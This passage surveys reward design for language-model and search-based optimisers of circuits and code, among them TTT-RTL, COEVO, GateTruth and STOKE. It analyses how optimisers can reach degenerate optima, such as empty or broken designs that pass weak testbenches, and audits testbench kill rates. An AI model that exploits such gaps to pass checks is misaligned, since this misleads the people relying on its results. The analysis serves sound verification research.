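Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, trained several models of about seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. Besides a small reward for formatting, each description can earn rewards at four stages:

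1. It earns 1 if the compiler accepts the syntax.
2. It earns 1 if the circuit passes every test in the testbench.
3. It earns 1 if the tools can build the circuit from standard cells.
4. For power, delay and area separately, it earns the reference design's figure divided by its own.

Evaluation stops at the first failure, and all later rewards are zero. This is a gated reward, which rewards low area, delay and power only after the design has passed a correctness check. An empty design that fails the simulation therefore gets no reward for its tiny area. Chen and colleagues say they use the gate to save computing time, since synthesis is slow and pointless on a broken circuit, so the protection against empty designs is a by-product.

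The rewards for area, delay and power can be far larger than the others, which never exceed 1, so the training procedure rescales each reward separately. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the procedure subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no rescaled value can exceed √7, or about 2.6, however small, fast or power-efficient the design is. The procedure then adds up the rescaled rewards, with a fixed weight on function and a weight on syntax that shrinks as more of the answers compile.

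The training raised the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder solved within five attempts on RTLLM v1.1, a public set of circuit-design tasks, from 48.3 to 87.2 per cent. The training also included supervised fine-tuning on about 29,000 examples, so the gain does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

### The arithmetic of the gate

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, check syntax, function and cost in the same order but train the model on one design at a time. Their method, TTT-RTL, starts from a pool that contains a single empty implementation with a reward of 0. In each of 100 steps, it takes four starting points from the pool, has the model write several new versions from each, evaluates them, keeps the best and updates the model. Every prompt includes a working reference design with its costs and requests a cheaper one. The reward is

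r = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (reference cost / design cost).

Function is 1 if the design passes every test and 0 otherwise, and cost is usually the PPA product. The reference design scores 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1.

If evaluation continued after a failure, a design that compiles but does none of the required work would score 0.1 + 10x, where x is the reference cost divided by the design's cost. It would beat the reference once x exceeded 1.1, when its cost was about 9 per cent lower. The last column of the table gives the weight on function above which the reference would win even if a failure did not stop evaluation.

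| Cost of the non-working design (% of reference) | Its score without the gate | Its score with the gate | Weight on function needed without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 100.1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 1 | 1,000.1 | 0.1 | 990 |

The actual weight on function is 1, which on its own would be too small to stop the search from dropping the function. The gate prevents the degenerate optimum, and would do so even if the weight were zero, because a working design would still score something for its cost on top of the 0.1 and a failing one would not. The weight mainly helps correct designs that are high-cost. A correct design at ten times the reference cost scores 2.1 instead of 1.1.

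### Why the cost reward needs a ceiling

The required weight in the table grows without limit because the reward divides by the cost. Each halving of the cost doubles the cost reward, which has no upper limit as the cost approaches zero. In the AND and parity examples, where the score added up gates, a finite weight was always enough. A finite weight would also be enough here if the reward subtracted 10 × (design cost / reference cost). An empty design would then score at most 10 more than the reference on cost, and any function weight above 10 would outweigh that.

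The gate removes this incentive only for designs that fail the testbench. A broken design that passed with a PPA product 1 per cent of the reference's would score 1,001.1, about 90 times the reference's score. Three of the designs TTT-RTL returned in its main experiment have a PPA product below 2 per cent of the reference's, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the testbenches.

One remedy is to cap the cost score, as Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, does in a benchmark for chip-writing models. A design scores zero if it fails the syntax checks, the simulation or, where the task has one, a formal check, and also if it is too slow for the task's clock. Bhadra intends this gate to stop submissions that cut function to save area, and acknowledges that it can be no better than the tests behind it. For designs that pass, the score is

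100 × min(p, 1.5) / 1.5,

where p is the geometric mean of the three ratios of reference to design, for area, delay and power. The reference has p = 1 and scores 66.7. A design at p = 1.5 scores 100, and further savings add nothing.

The cap is meant to stop one extreme figure from dominating the score. Suppose a design has a thousandth of the reference area but twice its delay and power. Its p is the cube root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6.3, which would score 420 without the cap and scores 100 with it. The cap doesn't affect milder cases. With a tenth of the area and twice the delay and power, p is about 1.36 and the score is 90.5, well above the reference design's score, although the design is worse on two of the three measures. Bhadra gives this example and notes that limits on each measure would deal with it, but GateTruth doesn't have them. Area and estimated power are also closely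 correlated across the 60 reference designs (r ≈ 0.90), so the score nearly counts size twice.

A cap cannot replace the gate, because without the gate an empty design could score up to 100 in GateTruth, while the reference would score 66.7. A cap does, however, make a finite weight on function sufficient again. If TTT-RTL capped its cost ratio at 1.5, a non-working design could score at most 15.1 without a gate, and any weight on function above 5 would make the reference score higher. This is the best case for a soft term in chip design, because the designer could choose a safe weight knowing only the cap and the weight on cost.

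### What the gated search achieved

The main experiment used RTLLM v2.0, a later version of the benchmark in which each task has a specification, a testbench and a human-written reference design. TTT-RTL found a design that passed the testbench for 48 of 49 tasks. On the 44 tasks that all the compared methods solved, its designs had a geometric-mean PPA product of 0.349 times the reference, a cut of 65.1 per cent. The strongest baseline, an evolutionary search called REvolution that leaves the language model unchanged, achieved a cut of 26.1 per cent. A few very small ratios can greatly lower a geometric mean. By arithmetic mean, the cuts are 47 per cent for TTT-RTL and 19 per cent for REvolution.

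The comparison has weaknesses. TTT-RTL trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, whereas the baselines used commercial models from OpenAI, so the results reflect differences between the models as well as the methods. Zhou and colleagues name the baseline model as GPT-4o-mini, but *COEVO* (Ping, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which published the baseline figures, names it as GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison also leaves out the COEVO method itself, although its results are in the same table as the baseline figures. On the same 44 tasks, COEVO's areas, delays and powers work out at a cut of roughly half. The best published method was therefore much closer to TTT-RTL than the figure of 26.1 per cent suggests.

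The second experiment used the XuanTie C910, an open-source processor core with hand-tuned code. One of its units predicts where the first 1 will appear in the result of a floating-point addition. The quantity to minimise was area times delay, without power, and TTT-RTL reduced it by 59.4 per cent. The original unit checks for the first 1 in a single chain of 24 cases. The new version splits the 24 bits into six groups of four, selects the first group that contains a 1 and then finds the position within it. Delay fell by 40 per cent and area by 32 per cent.

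This result comes from a single run and is at the top of the observed range. The best rewards in repeated development runs ranged from 15.6 to 25.7, or cuts of 31 to 59 per cent. Four runs with the same method averaged 21.96, or a cut of about 52 per cent.

### The case against a strict gate

A strict gate gives the model no help until a design passes every test. TTT-RTL trains the model by comparing the versions it wrote from the same starting point. If every version compiles but fails the simulation, they all score 0.1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

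In the C910 experiment, two simpler methods found no correct design in 3,200 attempts each. One sampled from the model without training it, and the other trained it with a standard method and started every attempt from scratch. Both had a working reference design in their prompts, and an exact copy of it would have scored 11.1. Zhou and colleagues list best rewards of 1.00 and 0.89 for these runs, although under their formula a design that fails the simulation cannot score more than 0.1.

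Seven other configurations used the same gate and the same number of attempts, and all found correct designs with a lower cost than the reference. One also started every attempt from scratch but used a training rule that favours the best version in each group, and it cut the cost by 13.3 per cent. The gate therefore made the task hard to start, but not impossible. Each configuration ran once, and none gave partial credit for function, so the experiment doesn't show how much a graded reward would have helped.

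A reward can give partial credit for function and still count cost only for designs that pass every test. If TTT-RTL rewarded the share of tests passed, a failing design would still score below 1.1 and a working design would score above it. The model would then be rewarded for each failing test it fixed. This helps only if partial success leads towards a complete design. For example, a design that always outputs 0 would earn almost full credit as an eight-input AND gate, although it contains none of the required circuit.

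In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) use this kind of partial credit to train a model for correctness alone. A description gets no reward if it doesn't compile, some reward if it compiles and its module name and ports partly match the specification, and more if they match fully. Yosys then checks whether the design is equivalent to a reference design. A pass gets the maximum reward, and a near miss gets slightly less. The reward has no cost term, so an empty design gains nothing from being small.

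EARL solved 68.9 per cent of the RTLLM v1.1 tasks within five attempts, against 54.2 per cent for the best earlier reinforcement-learning method in the comparison. It also restricts training to the words of the code that the model is least certain about. The published ablations vary this restriction and the learning algorithm, but none removes the partial credit, so its contribution is unknown.

### Letting incomplete designs survive for a while

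COEVO gives partial credit for passing some tests while also reducing cost. It keeps a population of ten designs and has a language model repair, restructure and combine them over ten generations. It scores each design on the share of tests it fails, its area, its delay and its power. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. The search favours designs that no other design dominates.

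On its own, this rule would keep the empty design. No working circuit can be as small, so none can dominate it, and it would count as one of the best available trade-offs however many tests it failed. A high enough weight on correctness would reject the empty design, but a plain comparison on four figures uses no weights.

COEVO deals with the completely empty circuit during synthesis. If the synthesiser reduces a design to zero cells, COEVO treats this as a failure, has the model attempt a repair and ranks the design last on all three costs if the repair doesn't work. For other incomplete designs, it relies on a minimum share of tests passed, which rises with the generation t:

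minimum share = 0.25 + 0.75 × (t/10)².

The minimum correctness is about 0.26 in the first generation, 0.44 in the fifth, 0.86 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth, so the final selection requires full correctness, as measured by COEVO's own testbench. Ping and colleagues present the method as a relaxation of the constrained problem, but it restores the constraint by the end.

The rising minimum removes some poor designs much later than others. Suppose the tests covered the truth table evenly and there were no zero-cell rule. A constant output for eight-input parity, which is right half the time, would be excluded in the sixth generation. An AND of two of the inputs, in place of the eight-input AND, is right on 75 per cent of rows and would last until the ninth. A constant 0 in place of the eight-input AND would last until the tenth, because only a minimum above 99.6 per cent excludes it.

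On RTLLM v2.0, COEVO produced correct designs for 48 of 49 tasks, against 46 for the best competing method. It had the lowest PPA product outright on 37 tasks and tied for the lowest on another six. Without the rising minimum, it produced correct designs for 45 tasks and had the lowest product outright on 32, so some form of gate helped.

The evidence that incomplete designs help is weaker, because Ping and colleagues did not test the effect of requiring full correctness from the first generation on its own. In the closest test, they made correctness pass-or-fail and also replaced the separate cost figures with a weighted sum. Outright wins fell to 26, but either change could have caused the drop.

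Their worked example doesn't settle the matter either. It follows a small control circuit that passed 86.4 per cent of tests in the first generation, with costs already about 20 per cent below the reference. The model repaired the circuit in the second generation and kept the savings, as the method intends. In the fifth generation, it replaced the whole structure, which brought the area saving to 43 per cent. The circuit was fully correct by then, so a strict gate would have allowed the same step.

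### Rewarding a varied set of circuits

Engineers often want several designs to choose from, such as one with low power and another with low delay. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce such a set one circuit at a time, with the earlier circuits and their costs in the prompt. A circuit that fails its testbench gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets 1 plus the amount by which it extends the range of available trade-offs. The reward is again gated, so a failing circuit gets no credit for low cost.

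The method measures the extension by computing the ratio of reference to design for power, delay and area and treating the three ratios as the sides of a box. A circuit that matches the reference has a box of volume 1, so as the first in its set it earns 2. An exact copy adds no new volume and earns 1. A circuit with half the power and twice the area has the same PPA product as the reference, but half of its box lies outside the first one, so it earns 1.5. Takeshita and colleagues capped the added volume at 3 because large variations in reward made training unstable. The cap also limits the reward for a circuit with an extremely low PPA product to 4.

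They compared the methods by the volume that each set of circuits covered, as a percentage of the volume covered by the best circuits from all methods pooled. With CodeV-R1-Distil-7B, this training raised the coverage of sets of ten circuits from 38.4 to 43.2 per cent. With VeriReason-3B, a smaller model, coverage rose from 19.1 to 32.4 per cent.

Two simpler rewards produced a different kind of degenerate optimum. One rewarded only passing the testbench, and the other also rewarded low cost. Both made CodeV's first circuit better than the untrained model's. But after ten circuits the sets covered only 33.5 and 32.0 per cent, less than without any training, because the models often repeated circuits. A copy of a working circuit receives the same reward as the original, so neither reward encouraged the models to write new ones.

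## When the correctness test has gaps: an audit of chip-design testbenches

A gated reward gives a broken design full credit for low cost if the design passes its testbench. How often this can happen depends on how many faults the testbench misses. Bhadra looked through the papers and documentation of ten other benchmarks for chip-writing models and found none that reports this number. The GateTruth paper, whose capped score appeared above, is mainly an attempt to supply it.

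### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing measures a testbench by running it on deliberately broken circuits. A program makes many copies of a working design and puts one small fault into each, such as an inverted output or a "less than" in place of a "less than or equal". The share of these copies that the testbench rejects is its mutation kill rate.

A small example is the eight-input AND, built as a chain of seven gates. Changing one gate to an OR makes the circuit wrong on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the 256 truth-table rows, depending on the gate's position. Inverting the output gives an eighth faulty circuit, wrong on every row. A testbench that tries 20 random rows catches between five and six of the eight on average, a kill rate of about 70 per cent. It also misses the all-ones row more than nine times out of ten, and so accepts a circuit that always outputs 0.

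A better test uses nine rows: the all-ones row and the eight rows with a single 0. It catches all eight faults and the constant 0. But a chain of seven exclusive-NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, also passes. That chain is wrong on 127 rows, and if every two-input gate costs 1, it costs no more than the AND. A kill rate of 100 per cent therefore covers only the faults that somebody chose to inject, and an optimiser may find others even when passing the test is a hard constraint.

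### The audit of RTLLM v2.0

GateTruth is a single-author preprint from August 2026 by Bhadra, an independent researcher. It applied mutation testing to RTLLM v2.0, the benchmark on which TTT-RTL and COEVO reported their savings. The audit first ran each of the 50 reference designs on its own testbench, and 46 passed. It then injected nine kinds of fault wherever they fitted, producing 775 faulty circuits.

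The testbenches caught 440 of them and accepted 320. The other 15 ran out of time even after a longer second attempt, and Bhadra counted them as not caught. The pooled kill rate is therefore 56.8 per cent. The median rate per design is higher, at 74.0 per cent, because designs with many possible faults tend to have weaker testbenches. Thirteen testbenches caught everything, three caught nothing, and 33 of the 46 fell below the 95 per cent minimum that Bhadra sets for GateTruth's own tasks.

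The designs had between 1 and 115 faults each, so some of these rates are based on very few. But small numbers do not explain the low rates, because the median kill rate was 100 per cent among the third of designs with the fewest faults and 61.4 per cent among the third with the most.

The detection rates may be somewhat too low, because Bhadra did not remove injected changes that leave a circuit's behaviour the same, and no test can catch those. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of faults, because the testbenches missed 80 per cent of those that inverted a bitwise operation but only 12 per cent of those in one group of inverted outputs. Nearly half of the 775 faults made a register keep its old value.

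Of the four designs that dropped out, two used language features that the simulator lacks, and one may have failed because of the order in which the simulator processes events. The fourth, a divider called radix2_div, has a reference design that fails its own testbench. For 123 divided by 123, the reference returns hexadecimal 6400 instead of the testbench's correct value, 0001. Bhadra ran this test in only one simulator.

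This kind of audit needs a working design that the auditor can deliberately break. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions of its CVDP benchmark to keep them out of training data, and Bhadra found no usable reference among the 302 tasks inspected, so outsiders can't measure its testbenches this way.

### Errors in the auditor's own suite

Bhadra also applied the method to the testbenches of GateTruth's 60 generation tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported that all 60 met the 95 per cent floor, but the corrected figure is 46.

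For 12 of the tasks, the program had skipped 72 faults that Bhadra had judged harmless by reasoning alone. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches caught 36, so those 36 changed the circuit's behaviour. Including all 72 reduced the count to 49. An external review then found that the program treated a faulty circuit as caught if it did not compile, or if only a separate formal check had rejected it. Accepting only simulation failures reduced the count to 46.

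The review found a worse bug in the same program. If the hidden tests were missing, every faulty circuit produced the same set-up error, which the program recorded as a catch. Bhadra reproduced a score of 11 out of 11 with no hidden tests installed. The program now runs the unmodified reference first and stops if the reference fails.

The kill rate had also become a target, so Goodhart's law applied to the testbenches as well as the circuits. Bhadra had revised ten testbenches to reach the floor. Before the revision, their median rate was 77.5 per cent, close to RTLLM's 74.0. Part of the revision was using the skip list to exclude faults that lowered the rate. Only three of the ten reach the floor under the corrected count.

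The RTLLM figures are less exposed to these errors. The skip list applied only to GateTruth's own tasks, and every RTLLM reference had to pass before the program injected any faults. The RTLLM count includes 13 faulty circuits that failed to compile, and removing them lowers the pooled rate slightly, to 56.0 per cent. A second run on nine of the designs gave identical results. However, the paper reports no independent replication, and AI coding assistants drafted much of the suite, with Bhadra as the only reviewer.

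### Weak testbenches and large savings

TTT-RTL trained a model to shrink these same RTLLM designs, with the testbench as its only check on function. If weak testbenches pass broken circuits, the largest savings might appear in the designs whose testbenches have the lowest kill rates. The GateTruth paper gives kill rates for 15 designs, and Zhou and colleagues list every design's PPA product relative to the reference. Neither paper compares the two sets of figures, so the table below does. It also includes the divider and the best result from the three earlier methods compared with TTT-RTL.

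| Design | Faults caught (%) | TTT-RTL: PPA product relative to reference | Best of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| adder_8bit | 0 | 0.014 | 1.152 |
| edge_detect | 0 | 0.086 | 0.904 |
| square_wave | 0 | 0.108 | 0.954 |
| serial2parallel | 30.8 | 0.782 | 1.000 |
| synchronizer | 50 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| adder_pipe_64bit | 51.6 | 0.094 | 0.423 |
| parallel2serial | 53.8 | 0.726 | 0.771 |
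| multi_pipe_8bit | 56.7 | 0.149 | 1.000 |
| RAM | 60 | 1.036 | 1.026 |
| multi_booth_8bit | 81.8 | 0.691 | 0.918 |
| freq_divbyodd | 88.2 | 0.425 | none worked |
| ROM | 100 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| adder_bcd | 100 | 0.943 | 0.617 |
| freq_div | 100 | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| multi_8bit | 100 | 0.311 | 0.153 |
| radix2_div | reference fails | 0.011 | 0.973 |

The top and bottom rows look suspicious. All three designs whose testbenches caught nothing shrank to about a tenth of the reference or less. On those designs, the earlier methods barely improved on the reference or did worse. The divider whose reference fails its own testbench has one of the two lowest ratios in the benchmark.

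The rest of the table does not follow this pattern. TTT-RTL cut the PPA product by more than two thirds on multi_8bit, whose testbench caught every fault, but only modestly on serial2parallel, whose testbench missed most faults. Across the 15 designs with a kill rate, the rank correlation between that rate and TTT-RTL's ratio is about 0.46. Without the three designs at 0 per cent, it is about −0.03. The 15 are not a random sample, because Bhadra chose them for extreme rates, time-outs and other peculiarities.

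The three zeros also differ in how strong they are as evidence. The adder's rate rests on one fault, an inverted sum, but it is hard to think of a more basic one. The square_wave design had six faults, and the undetected ones include two inverted outputs. All ten faults in edge_detect involved a register that keeps its old value, so that result shows only that the testbench misses this kind of fault.

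A kill rate describes the testbench and is only indirect evidence of what TTT-RTL's circuits compute. The eight-bit adder's PPA product is a stronger hint. It is 0.014 times the reference, which puts it between 4 and 6 (in square micrometres × nanoseconds × microwatts), depending on which measurement of the reference is used. The benchmark's three-bit comparator, a much simpler circuit, has a reference product of 9 or 10. The adder's product is therefore implausibly small for a working circuit, so either the adder lacks part of its function or the measurement is wrong.

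Zhou and colleagues report that the timing tool returns a delay of 0 ps for a small number of designs, which they don't name, and that the PPA product then reflects only area. They say this affects all the compared methods equally. That might not hold for the adder, because they measured an ordinary delay of 0.34 ns for the reference, and a zero for the new circuit alone would lower its ratio. Both explanations could also be true, since a circuit with constant outputs has no signal path for the tool to time.

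The two set-ups differed, possibly in their versions of the tools or the benchmark. TTT-RTL returned a passing design for ring_counter, which Bhadra could not run at all in the same simulator. Testing the adder on every input would be easy, because two eight-bit operands have only 65,536 combinations, or twice that with a carry input. Zhou and colleagues say they will release all the generated circuits.

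Even if all three suspicious circuits were broken, most of the reported saving would remain. Leaving them out of the 44 designs behind the headline figure lowers the average saving from 65.1 to about 60 per cent. The divider was already excluded from the 44 because one of the earlier methods failed on it.

### A thousand tests for the C910 unit

For the unit from the C910 processor, Zhou and colleagues wrote their own testbench, which runs the new circuit alongside the original and compares the outputs on about 1,050 input vectors. They describe the resulting saving as "a functional-equivalence claim". The unit takes two 24-bit operands and one mode bit, so it has 2^49, or about 5.6×10^14, possible inputs, of which the tests cover roughly one in 500 billion.

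The vectors are better than that proportion suggests, because only 800 are random. The rest include a single 1 moved through all 24 positions of each operand, operands with only two or three bits set, and pairs that differ in one bit, the case the unit was built for.

The change to the circuit is also narrow, since TTT-RTL rewrote only the second half of the unit. The unchanged first half passes it 24 signals, which have at most 16.8 million combinations, few enough for a simulator to try them all. The published excerpt of the new half looks correct on reading, assuming the reused cell flags a group of four bits exactly when the group contains a 1. This result therefore seems much safer than the adder's, though the tests alone do not prove that the new circuit is equivalent to the original. Zhou and colleagues list simulation-only checking among their limitations and name a formal check as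 the natural next step.

Testing with random vectors can, at best, put an upper limit on how often a circuit is wrong. If a circuit passes N vectors drawn evenly from all inputs, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails on less than about 3/N of them. For 800 vectors the limit is 0.4 per cent. A circuit that always outputs 0 has almost exactly that error rate as an eight-input AND, because it is wrong on only 1 of the 256 possible inputs. The limit also assumes that one circuit is tested on a fresh sample. A search that tries thousands of candidates against the same fixed vectors has thousands of chances to find one that fails only on inputs outside that set.

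### What equivalence checking proves

Equivalence checking replaces the sample with a proof. The checker gives two designs the same inputs, adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ, and uses a solver to search for an input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the designs agree on every input. Otherwise, it returns an input on which they disagree. For the eight-input AND, the solver would find the all-ones input at once, and the checker would reject the constant 0.

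Circuits with memory are harder to check because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. One method compares the two designs for a fixed number of clock cycles after a reset. A digital clock that counts seconds correctly but never advances the hour would pass a 20-cycle check. Another method, induction, shows that if the designs have agreed for a certain number of cycles, they must also agree on the next. The proof still needs separate evidence that they agree at the start.

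GateTruth uses induction for some of its repair tasks, in which a language model improves a working design. The induction has a depth of 20 cycles and a time limit of 60 seconds, and Bhadra claims equivalence only within that depth. The time limit matters because multipliers are slow to check. The checker ran out of time on four designs, all in two tasks that asked for a faster multiplier or multiply-accumulate unit. The program then stopped without measuring whether those four were fast enough.

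The check can also rule out good designs. A standard way to speed up a circuit is retiming, which moves registers across the logic so that no stage is much slower than the others. GateTruth's check can't prove a retimed design equivalent, and it may fail on a design whose registers have only been renamed. None of the seven models solved any of the three tasks that used the check. Bhadra has not shown that any design can satisfy both the check and the target, so the failures may be due more to the constraint than to the models.

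An ordinary pass/fail check can also be too strict. In GateTruth's generation tasks, the syntax checker treats certain warnings about mismatched bit widths as fatal. These warnings alone account for 99 of the 185 zero scores. Bhadra defends the rule as normal industrial practice but has not measured how many of the 99 designs would have worked.

Every equivalence check also needs a trusted design to compare against, which a model writing a circuit from an English description may not have. The trusted design can also be wrong. If the reference for radix2_div is as faulty as it appears, a check against it would reject a correct divider and accept a smaller circuit with the same wrong quotients.

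### Optimisers that require equivalence

Several recent systems accept these limits and use the stronger constraint. EARL rewards only correctness, while two others reduce cost and apply an equivalence check to every candidate.

In *ARES*, Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2027) have a language model repeatedly edit a working circuit and keep each edit that lowers its PPA product. Every candidate must match the original design on 10,000 random vectors and then pass a formal equivalence check in a commercial tool. They add the formal check because random vectors can't exercise every structure.

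On three test designs, the method cut the PPA product by 18 to 34 per cent, depending on the design and the model. This is well below TTT-RTL's average, but the gap does not measure how much equivalence checking reduces the savings, because the designs were different and Cuyckens and colleagues used a commercial synthesiser, which makes many of the easy savings itself and leaves fewer for the model.

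Cuyckens and colleagues' constraint also has two gaps. The formal proof covers the circuit description but not the gate network that the synthesiser builds from it, which is tested only on the 10,000 vectors. For one arithmetic unit, they replaced equivalence with an accuracy test, which requires every output on 100,000 random blocks per number format to be within 0.1 per cent of a high-precision reference. That unit's PPA product also fell by far the most, from 174.8 to an average of 49.3. The unit started from an unoptimised draft by a language model, which probably explains much of the difference.

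The case for a formal check is clearest in work on clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock to registers that have nothing new to store. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2027) describes four language-model agents that rewrite a circuit to save power under a workload the user selects. One option is an idle workload, in which the circuit receives no requests.

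In a simulation of an idle circuit, a working design and an empty one behave almost identically. In the idle workloads for a serial interface, a memory-card controller and a processor core, 1 per cent or less of the signals that could switch did so. A design that never responded to anything would draw the least power and show almost no sign of failure on such a workload. Chang and colleagues exclude such designs by checking each rewrite for equivalence with the original before measuring its power. They also reject designs that miss the timing target or add more than 10 per cent to the area.

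With these constraints, the agents cut power by 23.6 per cent on average over five designs and three workloads, and by 59 per cent for an idle encryption circuit. Runs took up to 84 minutes, mostly for equivalence checking and synthesis. The equivalence check also rejected some circuits from a commercial power-saving tool because it could not verify them. Those circuits may have been wrong, or correct but hard to verify.

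GateTruth omits the equivalence check from the task where removing function would help most directly, a repair task that asks for a filter with at least 30 per cent less area. Bhadra marked this task as one where behaviour may change, so a hidden testbench is the only check on function. Claude Opus 4.8 met the target with a filter that had 55 per cent of the original area and used 37 per cent of the power, but was slower. The filter is not among the 14 generation tasks whose testbenches fall below the floor, but Bhadra has not certified the repair tasks separately. Bhadra calls the missing check a gap to close in future work. Nobody can now run an equivalence check on Claude's filter, because the program deleted every submitted repair design after scoring it.

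## Search for faster programs: correctness and running time in one score

Most of the chip-design systems check function first and count cost only for designs that pass. More than a decade earlier, a system for speeding up programs instead let incorrect programs compete during the search, on a score that combined correctness and running time. It required a proof of correctness only for the program it returned.

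### Random search with a proof at the end

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, built STOKE to speed up short pieces of machine code without loops. The user supplies a working program, called the target, and STOKE searches for a faster program with the same effect, called a rewrite. The score of a rewrite R for a target T is

score(R) = eq(R, T) + perf(R, T),

and lower is better. The first term is the violation, which is zero only if the two programs have the same effect. The second is the cost, for which STOKE adds up the typical delays of the instructions in R and subtracts the same sum for T. (The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, which would favour slow programs.) *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the score with an explicit weight on each term. In the original both weights are 1, so one wrong output bit counts as much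 as one clock cycle of delay.

STOKE measures the violation by running both programs on 32 test inputs and counting the output bits that differ, with extra penalties for memory faults and similar errors. An empty program has no delay, so it gets the best possible score for running time, but it usually does very badly on correctness. If it leaves random bits in a 64-bit output, about half of them are wrong, which adds roughly 1,024 to the score over the 32 tests. A rewrite has at most 50 instructions, most of which take only a few cycles, so a working program normally scores far better.

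The margin can be much smaller. One benchmark task is to round a number up to the next power of two, and a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Suppose every instruction takes one cycle and a correct rewrite needs 17 instructions. Ignoring the target's delay, which is the same for both programs, the correct rewrite scores 17. The zero program scores 1 for its single instruction plus 32 for one wrong bit in each of 32 tests, or 33 in total. With only 10 tests, it would score 11 and beat the correct rewrite. The number of tests therefore acts as a hidden weight on correctness, and here it must exceed 16 for the correct rewrite to win.

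A rewrite that passes every test goes to a solver, which tries to prove it equivalent to the target. If the proof fails, the violation is only 1. A rewrite that saves five cycles but is wrong on a few rare inputs can therefore score better than the correct program it came from. STOKE adds the solver's counterexample to the tests, so later candidates with the same fault fail them. More importantly, it returns the lowest-scoring program among those that meet the correctness requirement.

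This is the best case for a soft term, because the weight no longer has to exceed the threshold for the result to be safe. A weight that is too low wastes time on useless programs, but none of them can be the final answer. The search for speed also starts from the target, so it always has at least one correct program to return.

The proof is left until late mainly because it is slow. On the benchmarks, the solver completed well under 100 proofs per second, while the test emulator ran just under 500,000 test cases per second. The proof also covers only loop-free code and assumes that the program addresses its stack in a simple way. It treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs, which can make the solver reject a correct rewrite but not accept a wrong one.

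### Wrong programs as stepping stones

At each step STOKE makes a random change, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts one that raises the score by d with probability e^(−0.1d). For example, suppose a change removes an instruction with a delay of 3 cycles and makes one bit wrong in each of the 32 tests. The score rises by 29, and STOKE accepts the change about once in 18 attempts. A later change may correct the wrong bits without restoring the delay.

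A search restricted to correct programs would miss some of the best results. Schkufza and colleagues tested STOKE on Montgomery multiplication, a routine from the OpenSSL encryption library. At its highest optimisation setting, the compiler gcc builds one large product from four smaller multiplications. STOKE found a version that computes this product with a single instruction. Its program was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than gcc's, and slightly faster than code written by an expert. According to Schkufza and colleagues, no sequence of small correctness-preserving changes leads from gcc's version to STOKE's.

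STOKE rarely found code this good when it started from the target, even with wrong programs allowed. It would have had to build the new method beside the old one, which would have kept raising the score, and then delete the old one. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions and scores only correctness. The second starts from the target and any correct programs from the first phase, and scores both correctness and speed.

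The first phase needs a violation measure that falls as parts of the program become correct. The first version of the score treated a correct value in the wrong register (a storage slot in the processor) as a complete failure. The revised version adds a penalty of only 3 points for the wrong location. In the time a search with the revised version took to find a working Montgomery multiplication, a search with the first version did little better than random guessing.

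The first phase failed on three of the 25 bit-manipulation tasks, including rounding up to a power of two. In all three, a simple but completely wrong program gets all but one bit right, so the search gets stuck there. Schkufza and colleagues add that their method has trouble with any program that reduces a complex calculation to a single yes or no. The eight-input AND and parity circuits are of this kind, and their partial versions gave a step-by-step search just as little help. On the three failed tasks, STOKE still produced fast code by starting from the target.

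### AlphaTensor's charge for unfinished work

STOKE relies on a final proof to exclude unfinished programs, while a later system, AlphaTensor, penalises them for the work they leave undone. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaTensor to find ways of multiplying matrices with few multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight such multiplications, and a method that Strassen published in 1969 takes seven.

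AlphaTensor treats the search as a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products the answer needs. Each move subtracts a simple tensor that represents one multiplication. When only zeros remain, the moves make up a correct method. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of moves that can reduce it to zeros.

Every move subtracts 1 point from the score. If the moves run out before the tensor is zero, the score also drops by γ(S), an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor S. A player who could stop at S after t moves would score −t − γ(S), while one who continued from S and finished in the fewest possible moves would score −t − rank(S). Since γ(S) is never below rank(S), stopping early can at best tie with finishing in the fewest moves.

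The bound is the sum of the matrix ranks of the tensor's slices. The starting tensor for 2×2 matrices has four slices of rank 2, so a player who made no moves would get a penalty of 8. This equals the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method and is one more than in Strassen's. If the penalty had been fixed at 5, making no moves would have scored best. For 4×4 matrices, the penalty for making no moves is 64, while Strassen's method applied twice uses 49 multiplications.

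Stopping early saves at most the rank of the remaining tensor, and the violation is at least that large. The saving per unit of violation therefore never exceeds 1, so the threshold weight is at most 1, and any weight above 1 makes finishing strictly better. The designer doesn't need to know the best method in advance, because the penalty depends only on the work still to be done.

The rules of the game also prevent a player from stopping early, since the game continues until the tensor is zero or the moves run out. Every unfinished game has therefore received the penalty for the maximum number of moves, and any positive extra penalty ranks it below every finished one. The rank bound is still useful in training because it separates a nearly finished game from a poor one.

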